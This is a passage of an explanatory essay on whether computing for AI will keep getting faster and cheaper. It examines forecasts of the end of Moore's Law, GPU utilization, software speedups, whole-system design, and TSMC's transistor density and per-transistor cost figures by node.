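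In a 2022 interview with MIT News, Thompson said that much of the ingenuity in these fields goes into using increasingly powerful computers. A program that can use 100 times as much computing power is a new program, and nobody would have had a reason to write it without that power. If that is right, slower hardware progress would also slow algorithmic progress, and separating their contributions understates how much a weaker Moore's Law would slow AI.

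Thompson called the implications "quite worrisome". Specialized chips would offset part of the loss, but the gains from Moore's Law were so large that in many fields "other sources of innovation will not be able to compensate".

In chess, for example, if computing per dollar doubles every two years, a developer with a fixed budget can gain 242 rating points about every six and a half years. If the price of computing stops falling, the next 242 points require ten times the original budget, and the 242 after that require a hundred times the original budget. Few buyers would keep paying for long, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason.

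### An earlier forecast

Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* made a similar case in June 2023, but with later dates for the limits on chips. Constantin expected transistors to stop shrinking within a decade, for two independent reasons. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the chip industry's technology planning organization, predicted that printing circuits with light would reach its limits around 2029. Around 2030, transistors would also become so small that the energy needed to switch them would approach that of random heat, and they would start to switch by accident.

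At the pace of the time, the training compute of the largest models would have grown 631-fold by 2030. Constantin compared this with what the hardware might allow:

| Scenario | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep getting faster, with transistors stacked in layers | about 100× | about 100,000× |
| Chips stop getting faster in 2030 | about 100× | about 100× |
| Memory limits training | 3× | 17× |

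The figures for chip speed may be too high. Constantin estimated that Moore's Law would bring a 128-fold increase by 2030, which requires speed to double every year. Elsewhere in the essay, she gives a doubling time of about two years, which would yield only an 11-fold increase.

The forecast based on memory is the most pessimistic. Over 20 years, the speed of arithmetic grew 90,000-fold, while the rate at which memory delivers data grew only 30-fold. A six-month training run already spent about two and a half months moving data. If memory kept improving at the same rate, it would deliver about three times as much data by 2030 and 18 times as much by 2040, close to the growth in computing that Constantin allowed for. The essay suggested that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 if computing grew that slowly.

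OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, contrary to this scenario. The name doesn't show how much compute went into the model, but training compute in general has also grown faster than the scenario allows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has been growing fivefold each year, a rate that uses up a threefold allowance in about eight months. The calculation assumed that a whole training run shares one memory connection, but each accelerator in a cluster has its own memory.

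Constantin had noted that software could ease the memory limit. FlashAttention, a method that reads and writes memory less often, tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model. Constantin estimated that if such methods eased the limit tenfold, training compute could still grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2030. The failure of the memory forecast therefore does not refute the rest of the essay, and the dates it gives for when transistors will stop shrinking have not yet arrived.

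Dettmers concluded that AI itself would stall. Constantin thought the end of scaling might bring either an "AI winter", a period of little progress and funding, or faster but less predictable progress from new algorithms and small specialized models.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The claim that AI progress will become more expensive requires only that each gain take much more computing than the last and that the price of computing no longer fall fast enough to offset the increase. Prices could stop falling that fast later, even if GPU price-performance did not peak in 2018. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models GPUs as transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom, and it implies that improvement will become significantly harder around the mid-2030s. Epoch AI also cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the price of computing will level off after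 falling about a millionfold. On either view, costs eventually rise, but developers would have years of cheaper computing first.

Someone who expects a slowdown could also concede that new one-off features will keep appearing, and argue instead about how fast efficiency will improve. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that scaling can continue as long as hardware, algorithms and systems together keep doubling their efficiency, but that nobody has established how often those doublings will come. This version of the argument is much easier to defend because it allows a gain in one area to make up for a loss in another, but it makes no prediction until someone specifies the rate of doubling.

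Two objections challenge the claim that the gains have run out. A week after Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied that developers are using existing chips far below their capacity (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). A reader commenting on the essay objected that it ignores analog hardware such as memristors, components that hold information in their electrical resistance. Constantin had estimated that memristors and other replacements for transistors might speed up computing by 5 to 1,000 times, or might never work at scale. Dettmers's argument depends on these replacements failing or at least arriving late.

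Rising costs alone do not justify the forecast of one or two more years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and computing gets no cheaper, a run would cost $2.5 billion after one year, $12.5 billion after two and more than $300 billion after four. The two-year figure is only a little above the $1 billion to $10 billion that the report gives for the next generation of models. Even on Dettmers's assumptions about price, the cost would become prohibitive after closer to four years than two. An earlier end would require some other limit, such as a shortage of electricity or chips, and the essay does not quantify any.

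Other proposed limits could also slow AI progress. In a March 2026 interview, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel named ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, as the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that investors will lose patience if AI fails to earn enough revenue. Companies may then cut their spending sharply, and training compute would grow much more slowly. This could happen even if chips were still improving.

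Slower growth in computing would slow AI only if better algorithms did not compensate. Dettmers argues that they will not, because the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is "close to physically optimal". The essay does not derive this claim, and another part of it suggests otherwise. Dettmers observes that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have matched the leading models with few resources, and warns that research and software could outpace scaling and turn expensive data centers into a liability. If so, AI can progress without much more computing. The two passages are consistent only if the small companies caught up by using methods that others had already found, and cannot advance further that way.

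The claim in the essay's title also depends on an argument about robots. Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, and argues that data from the physical world is too expensive for robots to learn from it the way language models learn from text. Someone could reject that argument, or define AGI without physical work, and still expect the rising cost of computing to slow AI down.

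## The case that computing will keep improving

People who expect computing to keep improving disagree about where the improvement will come from. Some think transistors can still shrink a long way. Others accept that shrinking is nearly over but expect gains from better use of existing chips, faster software, or larger systems that combine many chips. These gains would be possible even if Moore's Law ended, so evidence that it is ending does not rule them out.

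### How far transistors could still shrink

By about 2000, premature announcements of the end of Moore's Law were already an industry joke. Over the next two decades, transistor density rose about 300-fold, doubling roughly every two and a half years, which was also the average pace over the 50 years to 2021. The early warnings often described real problems that engineers had to invent new techniques to get around. Chip speed sometimes suffered, but density stayed close to its trend.

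Past false alarms about the end of the trend are a good reason to ask for strong evidence before believing the next one. They are weaker evidence that the trend will last, since Dennard scaling also looked dependable for decades and then failed within a few years. Similarly, the price of DRAM, the main memory of most computers, fell exponentially until about 2010 and then stagnated.

Physics allows for denser chips than manufacturers make today. In 2021, Nvidia's GPUs had about 50 million transistors per square millimeter. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, implied about a billion by 2028, or 20 times as many. That is a little over four doublings, which would take about 11 years at the historical pace, so reaching a billion by 2028 would require faster progress. In the forecast, manufacturers stack transistors in layers after 2028, because flat ones would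 be near their smallest useful size.

Rough estimates suggest that physics allows transistors to be packed about 100 times more densely than in a stack of 100 ordinary chips, though nobody knows how to manufacture such a device. At a density of a billion transistors per square millimeter, each transistor occupies a square about 120 silicon atoms wide. A cube of that width holds fewer than two million atoms, and allowing ten times as much space for wiring and power gives about 20 million atoms per transistor. The stack, with each chip 40 micrometers thick, would use about two billion atoms per transistor. For comparison, DNA can store a bit in about 50 atoms.

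Flash memory chips had 144 layers by 2021, which makes stacking 100 layers of logic circuits more plausible. But flash chips give off little heat because most of the chip is idle at any moment. Logic circuits switch constantly, so a stack of them would need a way to remove heat from the middle, perhaps through channels of cooling liquid inside the chip.

Energy is a harder problem than space, because a denser chip faces the same power limit that led to the dark silicon forecast. Smaller transistors may not save much energy, since a GPU uses much of its power to move data along wires.

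Sohail and colleagues replied to that forecast that all the transistors could run more slowly. Leading GPUs have room for this because they run near the top of their range, where a large increase in power brings only a small increase in performance. But repeated doublings would soon use up the power saved. Developers can also pay for more electricity, which in 2021 cost considerably less than the hardware it powered.

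DRAM also limits the benefit of cheaper transistors. It stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to detect at the far end of a wire. Manufacturers can't reduce the charge much, so they have made the capacitors taller and thinner, and some may soon be 100 times as tall as they are wide. In 2021, one core of Amazon's Graviton2 server processor cost roughly $5 to make, while the 4 gigabytes of memory assigned to it cost about $12. Halving the core's cost would have cut their combined cost by only 15%.

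Other kinds of memory might replace DRAM. For example, the company Nantero proposed storing bits in carbon nanotubes that electricity pushes together or apart. It expected each layer to hold 640 megabits per square millimeter, compared with 315 for Micron's newest DRAM at the time, and it expected to stack up to 128 layers. Most such proposals fail, but optimists argue that there are so many that one will probably succeed. This is plausible, but it isn't enough to predict when that would happen.

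Chips might also get cheaper without getting denser. The printed circuitry in television screens costs a tiny fraction as much per unit area as a chip, although it is far coarser. Researchers are working on ways to stamp fine patterns onto chips instead of printing them with light. If transistors stopped shrinking altogether, manufacturers could keep using the same factories for many years and would no longer have to recover the cost of developing the next generation. Prices would then fall, but only until they approached the cost of running the factories.

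### Unused capacity in existing chips

In a December 2025 reply to Dettmers, Dan Fu argues that performance could improve by another order of magnitude without new kinds of transistors, by matching software to hardware more closely and training with 4-bit numbers. Fu teaches at the University of California San Diego and leads Together AI's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. According to Together AI, Fu estimates that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% utilization, and that utilization is often below 10% during inference, when companies run finished models for users.

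Meta's reported training speed supports the 20% figure for Llama 4. In a passage quoted by the blogger Vladimir Nesov, Meta said it reached 390 trillion operations per second per GPU while training Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, with 8-bit numbers. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 1,980 trillion at that precision, so utilization was about 20%. The peak for 16-bit numbers is half as high, so utilization would be 39% if measured against it.

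The choice of peak may also explain why two estimates for DeepSeek-V3 differ. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* estimates 37% from public data, almost twice Fu's figure. If that estimate uses the 16-bit peak, it corresponds to about 18% of the 8-bit peak, which is close to Fu's figure.

Going from 20% to perfect utilization would make training five times as fast, but no large run comes close to perfect utilization. The H100s that Fernandez and colleagues tested reached 40% in the smaller cluster, so a doubling is a more realistic goal. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could also double the chips' peak speed, if the models still learn as well. Together, these would make training four times as fast, less than the tenfold gain Fu hopes for. Even a fivefold gain equals only about one year of growth in training compute at the recent pace. It would still be very valuable,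 because developers would get it from chips they already own.

Inference starts from lower hardware utilization, so in theory it has more room to improve. But memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text, and when it does, no software can bring the arithmetic units close to their peak performance.

Software can still make inference much faster. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how engineers running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X chip made 31 sets of changes in 26 days, raising output from about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per second per chip to 2,256. Each user also received text about four times as fast. The 110-fold gain is measured from the first version that worked at all, so it mostly reflects how poor the initial software was. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) also reports significant improvements for DeepSeek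 V4 in the weeks after its release. Measurements taken when a model comes out can therefore greatly understate what the chips can do.

Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Models in use in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and did not yet show the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation around the end of 2024, but many of those chips sat in data centers for another 6 to 12 months before they were powered up and used for training.

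Developers also have a practical reason to train on new hardware before serving models on it. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that the first batch of a new system is too small to serve a larger flagship model to every user. A developer can train the next model on that batch, then release the model once enough of the same hardware exists to serve it.

The lag means AI could keep improving for a year or two after chips stopped getting better. Dettmers also expected one or two more years of scaling, so this part of Fu's argument hardly contradicts the forecast. After that, the backlog of unused hardware would be gone, and further gains would need better chips, more of them, or better methods.

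Dettmers and Fu debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). Dettmers stressed the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by storing data in one place and processing it in another. Fu stressed how much performance developers leave unused. These are largely the same problem, since arithmetic units are often idle until data arrives. They differ on how much of this idle time software can remove. FlashAttention, which Fu helped develop, removed some of it without changing the chip, but no kernel can eliminate the time it takes to move data.

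Dettmers and Fu agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both thought the effect of AI depends heavily on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Both also recommended agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Dettmers advised people to use them or be left behind, and Fu said they had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, some of the hardest code in the field. Both warned that good results require clear instructions and expert judgment. They ended the conversation by discussing developments to watch in 2026, including a wider variety of chips, small specialized models and alternatives to the transformer.

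If agents can write kernels, the tuning that Fu's argument relies on would take engineers much less work. Developers could then recover unused capacity sooner and on more kinds of chips, although the chips' peak speeds would stay the same.

### Faster software on the same machine

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, accept that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller and argue that future gains will come from software, algorithms and hardware design. The title refers to physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which was about building things at the scale of atoms.

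The paper's main example is the multiplication of two large matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Tao Schardl, who co-wrote the paper, also teaches the example at MIT, and the figures below come from *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023). Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so multiplying them takes about 137 billion operations. The computer has 18 cores and a peak speed of 836 billion operations per second, at which the job would take 0.16 seconds.

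| Version of the program | Time (seconds) | Speedup from this step | Total speedup | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1× | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 9× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 118× | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization turned on | 54.6 | 3.3× | 385× | 0.3% |
| Work spread over all cores | 3.04 | 18× | 6,900× | 5.4% |
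| Matrices cut into blocks | 1.79 | 1.7× | 11,800× | 9.2% |
| Blocks divided again and again | 1.30 | 1.4× | 16,200× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,300× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,300× | 41.7% |

The Python program takes almost six hours. Python is an interpreted language, which means that another program has to work out what each statement means every time it carries the statement out. Chen explains in *Software Performance Engineering* (2025) that Java avoids part of this work by translating frequently used code into machine instructions while the program runs. A C compiler translates the whole program before it runs.

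The next step changes only the order of the three nested loops that do the multiplication, which doesn't affect the answer. The computer fetches data from main memory in 64-byte blocks, each big enough for eight of these numbers. C stores a matrix row by row, but the original program reads down the columns of one matrix, so it uses one number from a block and then jumps to another. In the better order, the program moves along the rows and uses all eight. The share of lookups that miss the cache falls from 7.7% to 1.0%, and the program runs 6.5 times as fast. The worst order takes about 17 times as long as the best.

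The biggest step is using all 18 cores, which makes the program almost 18 times as fast because the parts of a matrix multiplication are largely independent. Cutting the matrices into blocks then lets each core finish with a piece of data while it is still in the cache. Dividing the blocks repeatedly produces pieces that fit both the larger and the smaller caches. Finally, vector instructions apply the same operation to several numbers at once.

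A 53,000-fold speedup is nearly 16 doublings, or about 31 years of progress at one doubling every two years. The waste was so large partly because programmers had long been able to save effort by writing simple but slow code and relying on faster hardware to make up for it.

The gains cannot continue at this rate. The final version already runs at about 42% of the machine's peak, so even a perfect program would be only 2.4 times as fast. Each step removes a particular kind of waste, which can be removed only once. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will bring diminishing returns.

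Most of the speedup in the example was also already available in existing software. FastCode, the organization behind a version of the same course, notes that the hand-tuned program only matches Intel's existing math library. A Python programmer can call such a library with one line of code. When the developers of PyPy, a faster version of Python, repeated the experiment on another machine, a call to the NumPy library ran about 2,992 times as fast as plain Python (*Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark*, 2018).

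For years, AI developers have usually written their models in Python but run the heavy arithmetic in libraries that specialists have tuned for each chip. A training run at 20% utilization can speed up by at most a factor of five through better use of its hardware, whereas the plain Python program had room to speed up by a factor of more than 100,000. The example is therefore a much better guide to potential gains in ordinary software than in AI training.

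New models and chips waste some performance at first because existing libraries don't fit them perfectly. Tuning recovers this loss each time, as in the rapid gains on AMD's chip, but it mostly brings new hardware up to its potential.

Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later led the more pessimistic study of chess, weather forecasting and other fields. The two positions are compatible, because large gains from software can still fall short of Moore's Law, which sped up nearly every program without effort from users.

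### Whole systems instead of single chips

Nvidia argues that AI computing is improving faster than Moore's Law ever did, even though its chief executive has said that "Moore's law is dead. It's completely over". Wilson (2026) revisits that remark in *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang* and points to rising graphics card prices. Nvidia's explanation for the faster improvement is that the unit of progress has changed from the chip to the whole data center.

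Michael Kagan, Nvidia's chief technology officer, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Nvidia CTO Michael Kagan* that AI models began doubling in size every three months, which requires performance to grow 10- or 16-fold a year. Better silicon cannot supply that, so Nvidia connects more chips and designs them to work together. What Nvidia now calls a GPU can be a cabinet of 72 GPUs that software treats as a single machine. Developers then connect these cabinets, with up to about 100,000 GPUs in one building.

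Kagan uses an example to show why the network matters. If a task takes one GPU a second, a thousand GPUs could ideally finish it in a millisecond. But they must also exchange their results, which engineers try to schedule while the chips are calculating. If some messages arrive late, every chip has to wait. If the network's delays are unpredictable, it might be worthwhile to use only ten GPUs, even if the network's top speed is excellent. So Nvidia designs the parts of a data center together, including what Kagan describes as two kinds of computing chip and five kinds of network chip.

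A faster system is not necessarily cheaper per calculation, however. In the ideal case, a thousand GPUs finish a task a thousand times faster than one GPU but use the same total GPU time. Most of the extra speed comes from buying more hardware, which does not replace falling prices. A better network lowers the cost of each calculation only by reducing wasted chip time.

Fernandez and colleagues measured a 37% loss in their 2,048-GPU cluster. A perfect network that prevented all of it would raise the cluster's output by a factor of about 1.6. That would be valuable, but it is far less than a tenfold gain every year. The benefit could be larger in clusters of 100,000 GPUs, where more time could be lost.

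Kagan's figures also mix demand for computing with hardware performance. The 10- or 16-fold growth is what Kagan says AI models require. Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview does say that Nvidia improves the performance of entire systems about tenfold each year, but it does not specify the workload or control for the number of chips or their precision, power use or price. A tenfold gain from ten times the hardware would not make AI cheaper.

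Nvidia has a commercial interest in this account. It bought Kagan's networking company, Mellanox, for $7 billion and sells the cabinets and networks as well as the chips. If progress comes from whole systems, customers have a reason to buy every part from Nvidia, and a rival with a good chip has less to offer. *Forget the Chip Itself* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Huang spent much of a call with investors in May 2026 arguing that the chip was no longer the company's most important asset. The claim that Moore's Law is dead also helps Nvidia explain high prices to customers who expect each generation to be cheaper. Kagan praised the merger with Mellanox, then admitted to perhaps being "not objective".

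Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst who doesn't sell GPUs, makes a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He argues that AI's biggest gains come from designing models, kernels and chips to suit one another. DeepSeek, for example, designed parts of its model for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, so the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs. Patel says several twofold improvements multiply into a 100-fold gain.

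A 100-fold gain takes between six and seven doublings, and they multiply fully only if each speeds up the whole job. Dettmers's Tensor Core example shows that doubling arithmetic speed adds little once most of the time goes into moving data. Designing the parts together can help, since engineers can change the model or the kernel to move less data when faster arithmetic no longer helps. Patel and Dettmers differ mainly on whether engineers can find enough such changes in each generation.

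## Whether transistors are still getting denser and cheaper

Designing chips and models together matters more if transistors have nearly stopped improving. Whether they have depends on whether Moore's Law is measured by transistors per chip, density, or cost. The number of transistors on the largest chips has still roughly doubled every two years, partly because the chips have grown bigger. Density now rises much more slowly than it used to. The cost per transistor kept falling for years after many engineers said it had stopped, but it has probably started to rise at the newest node.

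### Transistors per chip

A public database now covers the first version. About five years ago Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, and Zachary Schmidt began collecting data on processors with money from a client at Sony PlayStation. They built on earlier collections, including one by Danowitz and colleagues, and later began working with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. MIT released the database on November 17, 2026 (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). It covers ordinary processors and GPUs, and the team plans to add other kinds of chips.

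Koomey had shown the first results a month earlier in *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026). Its main graph shows transistors per chip for ordinary processors from 1975 to 2025. It plots the geometric mean for each year, which keeps a few giant chips from dominating the average, and compares a regression line through all 50 years with a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing".

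A single regression line gives only one average rate, so evidence of slowing has to come from recent years falling below the earlier trend. The average across all chips can also fall below the trend for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. If companies release more small, cheap processors, the average drops even if the best factories are on schedule.

Our World in Data takes the opposite view, that the two-year doubling has held for more than 50 years. *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 247 processors listed on Wikipedia, falls between these positions. It finds that transistor counts double every 2.12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.05 to 2.20. Over 50 years, that slower rate leaves a chip with less than 40% of the transistors that Moore's Law implies.

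In the same analysis, the doubling time lengthens from 2.08 years for the earlier half of the chips to 2.44 years for the later half, which means yearly growth falls from about 40% to 33%. The change is not statistically significant (p = 0.16), largely because recent chips vary so much, and the test could easily miss a real slowdown. The year of release explains 88% of the variation in the earlier half but only 35% in the later half, which mixes very different kinds of processor.

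Nvidia's largest GPUs allow a cleaner comparison, since each was close to the biggest chip the company could make. The densities below are Nvidia's transistor counts divided by the chips' areas.

| GPU | Year | Process | Transistors (billions) | Silicon area (mm²) | Millions per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 8.0 | 601 | 13 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 |
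| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 208 | about 1,600 | about 130 |

The transistor count rose 26-fold in nine years, slightly faster than a doubling every two years. Density rose about tenfold, a doubling every 2.7 years, and the rest of the increase came from greater area. The clearest example is the last step, from the H100 to the B200. Both use versions of the same manufacturing process, and most of the increase came from putting two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package.

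Nvidia switched to building GPUs from several dies because it had little room to enlarge a single die. The machines that print circuits expose at most 26 by 33 millimeters at once, or 858 square millimeters, and Nvidia's dies were already close to that limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the switch and points out that smaller dies also waste less silicon, because a defect ruins less of it. Nvidia had sold boards with two GPU dies before, but the connection between them was slow. The new link is fast enough for software to treat the two dies as one GPU.

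A company that doubles the count by adding a second die pays about twice as much for silicon, unless transistors have also become cheaper.

### Density by node

In the industry's first decades, each new process node doubled density. James writes in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* that this cut the cost per transistor by 20 to 30% a year. If the cost per area stays flat, doubling density every two years cuts the cost per transistor by 29% a year, and doubling it every three years cuts it by 21%, both within that range.

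TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, has announced much smaller gains for its recent nodes. The table lists logic and SRAM, the fast memory built into the chip, in separate columns because they no longer shrink at the same rate. The whole-chip figures are for a mixed design, which TSMC has defined as 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits.

| Node | Volume production | Logic density | Whole-chip density | Area of one SRAM cell (µm²) |
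|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | | | 0.027 |
| N5 | 2020 | 1.8× N7 | | 0.021 |
| N3E | 2023 | 1.6× N5 | 1.3× N5 | 0.021 |
| N2 | late 2025 | | 1.15× N3E | about 0.0175 |
| A16 | announced for late 2026 | | 1.07–1.10× N2P | |
| A14 | announced for 2028 | 1.23× N2 | 1.2× N2 | |

N3E is the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process, and N2P is an improved version of N2. The "A" in A16 and A14 stands for angstroms (tenths of a nanometer), but like the nanometer names, these names don't correspond to any dimension on the chip.

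AMD's new server processors use N2 and have begun shipping to customers, according to TechSpot's *AMD launches Zen 6 Epyc 9006 series with up to 256 cores* (2026).

From N5 to N2, the density of the mixed chip rose by 1.3 × 1.15, or about 50%, in five years. At that rate, it doubles in eight to nine years. Density would grow even more slowly from N2 to A14. Logic alone did better, but after the three years from N5 to N3E it was only 1.6 times as dense, compared with 2.8 times at the old pace.

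These comparisons come from TSMC, and a customer's results depend on the chip's design. The B200 fits about a third more transistors per square millimeter than the H100, although the two use almost the same process. Differences that large between chips can hide or exaggerate a generation of progress. TSMC's figures are therefore a better guide than the GPU table to how the process improved, though the table better shows what buyers received.

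### Why SRAM shrinks less

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds the bit, and two connect the loop to the wires used for reading and writing. The cell hardly shrank between N5 and N3E.

The first reason is that designers had already made the SRAM cell nearly as small as the process allowed. Much of the recent gain in logic density has come from simplifying the standard building blocks. For example, leading processes have built transistors from upright fins of silicon since about 2014, and engineers have reduced the number of fins in each logic transistor. The densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor, so engineers could not remove any.

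The second reason is that transistors vary randomly. The typical mismatch between neighbors is inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so halving the area makes the mismatch about 1.4 times as large. If the transistors in a memory cell differ too much, reading the cell can flip its stored bit. A logic circuit can tolerate some slow transistors, but nearly every memory cell has to work.

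The number of cells makes this harder. Intel's next server processor has 1.28 gigabytes of last-level cache, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*. That is about 10 billion cells and 61 billion transistors. If one cell in a billion failed, the processor would have about ten bad cells. Manufacturers include spare rows to replace some bad cells, but they can't rely on spares if a design fails often. At 38 megabits per square millimeter, the density both Intel and TSMC have reported for their newest processes, the cache would cover about 270 square millimeters.

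The effect on a whole chip follows the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If SRAM takes up a share s of the area, then

density gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ logic gain + s ÷ SRAM gain)

N3E makes logic 1.6 times as dense but leaves SRAM density unchanged. A chip whose area is 30% SRAM and 70% logic therefore becomes 1.36 times as dense, while one that is 80% SRAM becomes only 1.08 times as dense. SRAM's share of the area also grows at each step, so the next improvement in logic density helps less. In the first chip, this step raises it from 30% to 41%.

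When Cerebras moved its wafer-sized AI processor from TSMC's 7 nm process to 5 nm, for example, the number of transistors rose 54%, from 2.6 trillion to 4 trillion, but on-chip memory rose only 10%, from 40 to 44 gigabytes. Cerebras could have used more of the silicon for memory, but that would have left less room for arithmetic circuits.

Designers can instead move some of the memory off the expensive die. AMD has stacked extra 7 nm cache on top of 5 nm cores, because the 5 nm process would have raised the cache's price more than it reduced its size. This works for large caches, but memory that the arithmetic units use on every cycle has to stay next to them.

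N2's SRAM cell is about a sixth smaller than N3E's. The complete memory, including the circuits that read and write the cells, shrank less. SRAM is therefore getting denser again, but far too slowly to return to its old trend.

### The dispute over 28 nanometers

Many engineers say transistors stopped getting cheaper at the 28 nm node, which entered production around 2011. The claim rests largely on estimates by Handel Jones of the consulting firm International Business Strategies. He put the cost of a million logic gates at 1.94 cents at 40 nm, 1.40 cents at 28 nm, 1.42 cents at 20 nm and 1.62 cents at 16 nm. Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a chip startup, concluded in 2014 that Moore's Law had stopped at 28 nm. At a 2023 conference, Milind Shah of Google presented a chart that similarly showed the cost nearly flat since 28 nm.

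There was a good technical reason to expect a stall. Below 28 nm, the wires were too close together for the machines of the time to print in one exposure, so factories had to print some layers twice. This raised the cost of the 20 nm node, which still used the old flat transistors that leaked current. The 16 nm node switched to fin-shaped transistors but kept the 20 nm wire spacing, so it cost more without being much denser.

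Intel insisted in the mid-2010s that its own cost per transistor was still falling. Mack's estimate that cost per transistor was falling by about 17% a year in 2015 also contradicts the claim that it stopped falling at 28 nm. The most useful independent figures are in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (Khan and Mann, 2020), which estimates what a customer would have paid in 2020 for the same number of transistors at each node.

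| Node | Price of a finished wafer | Price of a chip with a fixed number of transistors |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $2,891 | $453 |
| 20 nm | $3,677 | $399 |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

On these figures, the price per transistor nearly halved between 28 nm and 7 nm, then stopped falling at 5 nm. But the estimates assume the full gain in density, which real chips rarely achieve. Nvidia's A100 was 4.9 times as dense as its 28 nm predecessor, on a wafer that cost 3.2 times as much, so its transistors were about a third cheaper. That reduction took three or four generations, while the industry had once managed nearly as much in a year.

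The two sides also measure different things. Jones forecast what new nodes would cost soon after launch, when defects are common and factories are not yet paid off. Khan and Mann compare nodes at a single date, when the 16 nm process was already mature. The pessimists were right that the first steps after 28 nm saved little money, but wrong to treat this as permanent.

### What a 2 nm transistor costs

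The cost of a working transistor depends on three things:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (wafer area × transistors per area × yield)

Yield, the share of silicon that ends up in working chips, is commonly approximated as falling exponentially with die area. With one defect per ten square centimeters, 90% of one-square-centimeter dies work, but only 45% of eight-square-centimeter dies, the size used in a leading GPU. Splitting the GPU into two equal dies and testing them before joining them raises the yield to 67%.

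Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that manufacturing cost per unit area has risen recently. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but Taiwanese press reports in 2025 put an N2 wafer at about $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the 3 nm generation. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, so the price per square millimeter rises from $0.28 to $0.42, ignoring waste at the edge.

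The silicon for a mixed chip that occupies 100 square millimeters in N3E costs $28.30. In N2, the same chip occupies 87 square millimeters and costs $36.90, so each transistor costs 30% more. If 90% of the chips work in N3E but only 80% in N2, which is plausible early in a node's life, the difference grows to 47%. At equal yield, N2 wafers would have to sell for $23,000 to match N3E's cost per transistor.

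By contrast, transistors became about 9% cheaper in the previous step, from N5 to N3E, because whole-chip density rose by 30% while the wafer price rose by about 18%. SRAM became 18% more expensive because its cell did not shrink.

These figures are TSMC's prices rather than its production costs. TSMC kept about 60% of its revenue as gross profit in 2025, and demand from AI companies gives it little reason to pass on savings. Prices might fall without any technical change if a rival offered an equivalent process. N2 prices may also fall as the process matures. Customers may accept a more expensive transistor if it uses less power, since the electricity saved over years in a data center can make up for the higher price.

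AI developers, though, care about the price of a transistor, which no longer falls by 20 to 30% a year as it once did. Design improvements can still increase a finished accelerator's performance per dollar.

### Factories and research

Wafers cost more partly because factories cost more. Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A new Samsung plant cost about $14 billion in 2015, so by that rule a new plant would cost about $67 billion by 2024. That year, TSMC planned to spend about $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or roughly $22 billion each. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size, but costs have clearly risen much less than the rule predicts.

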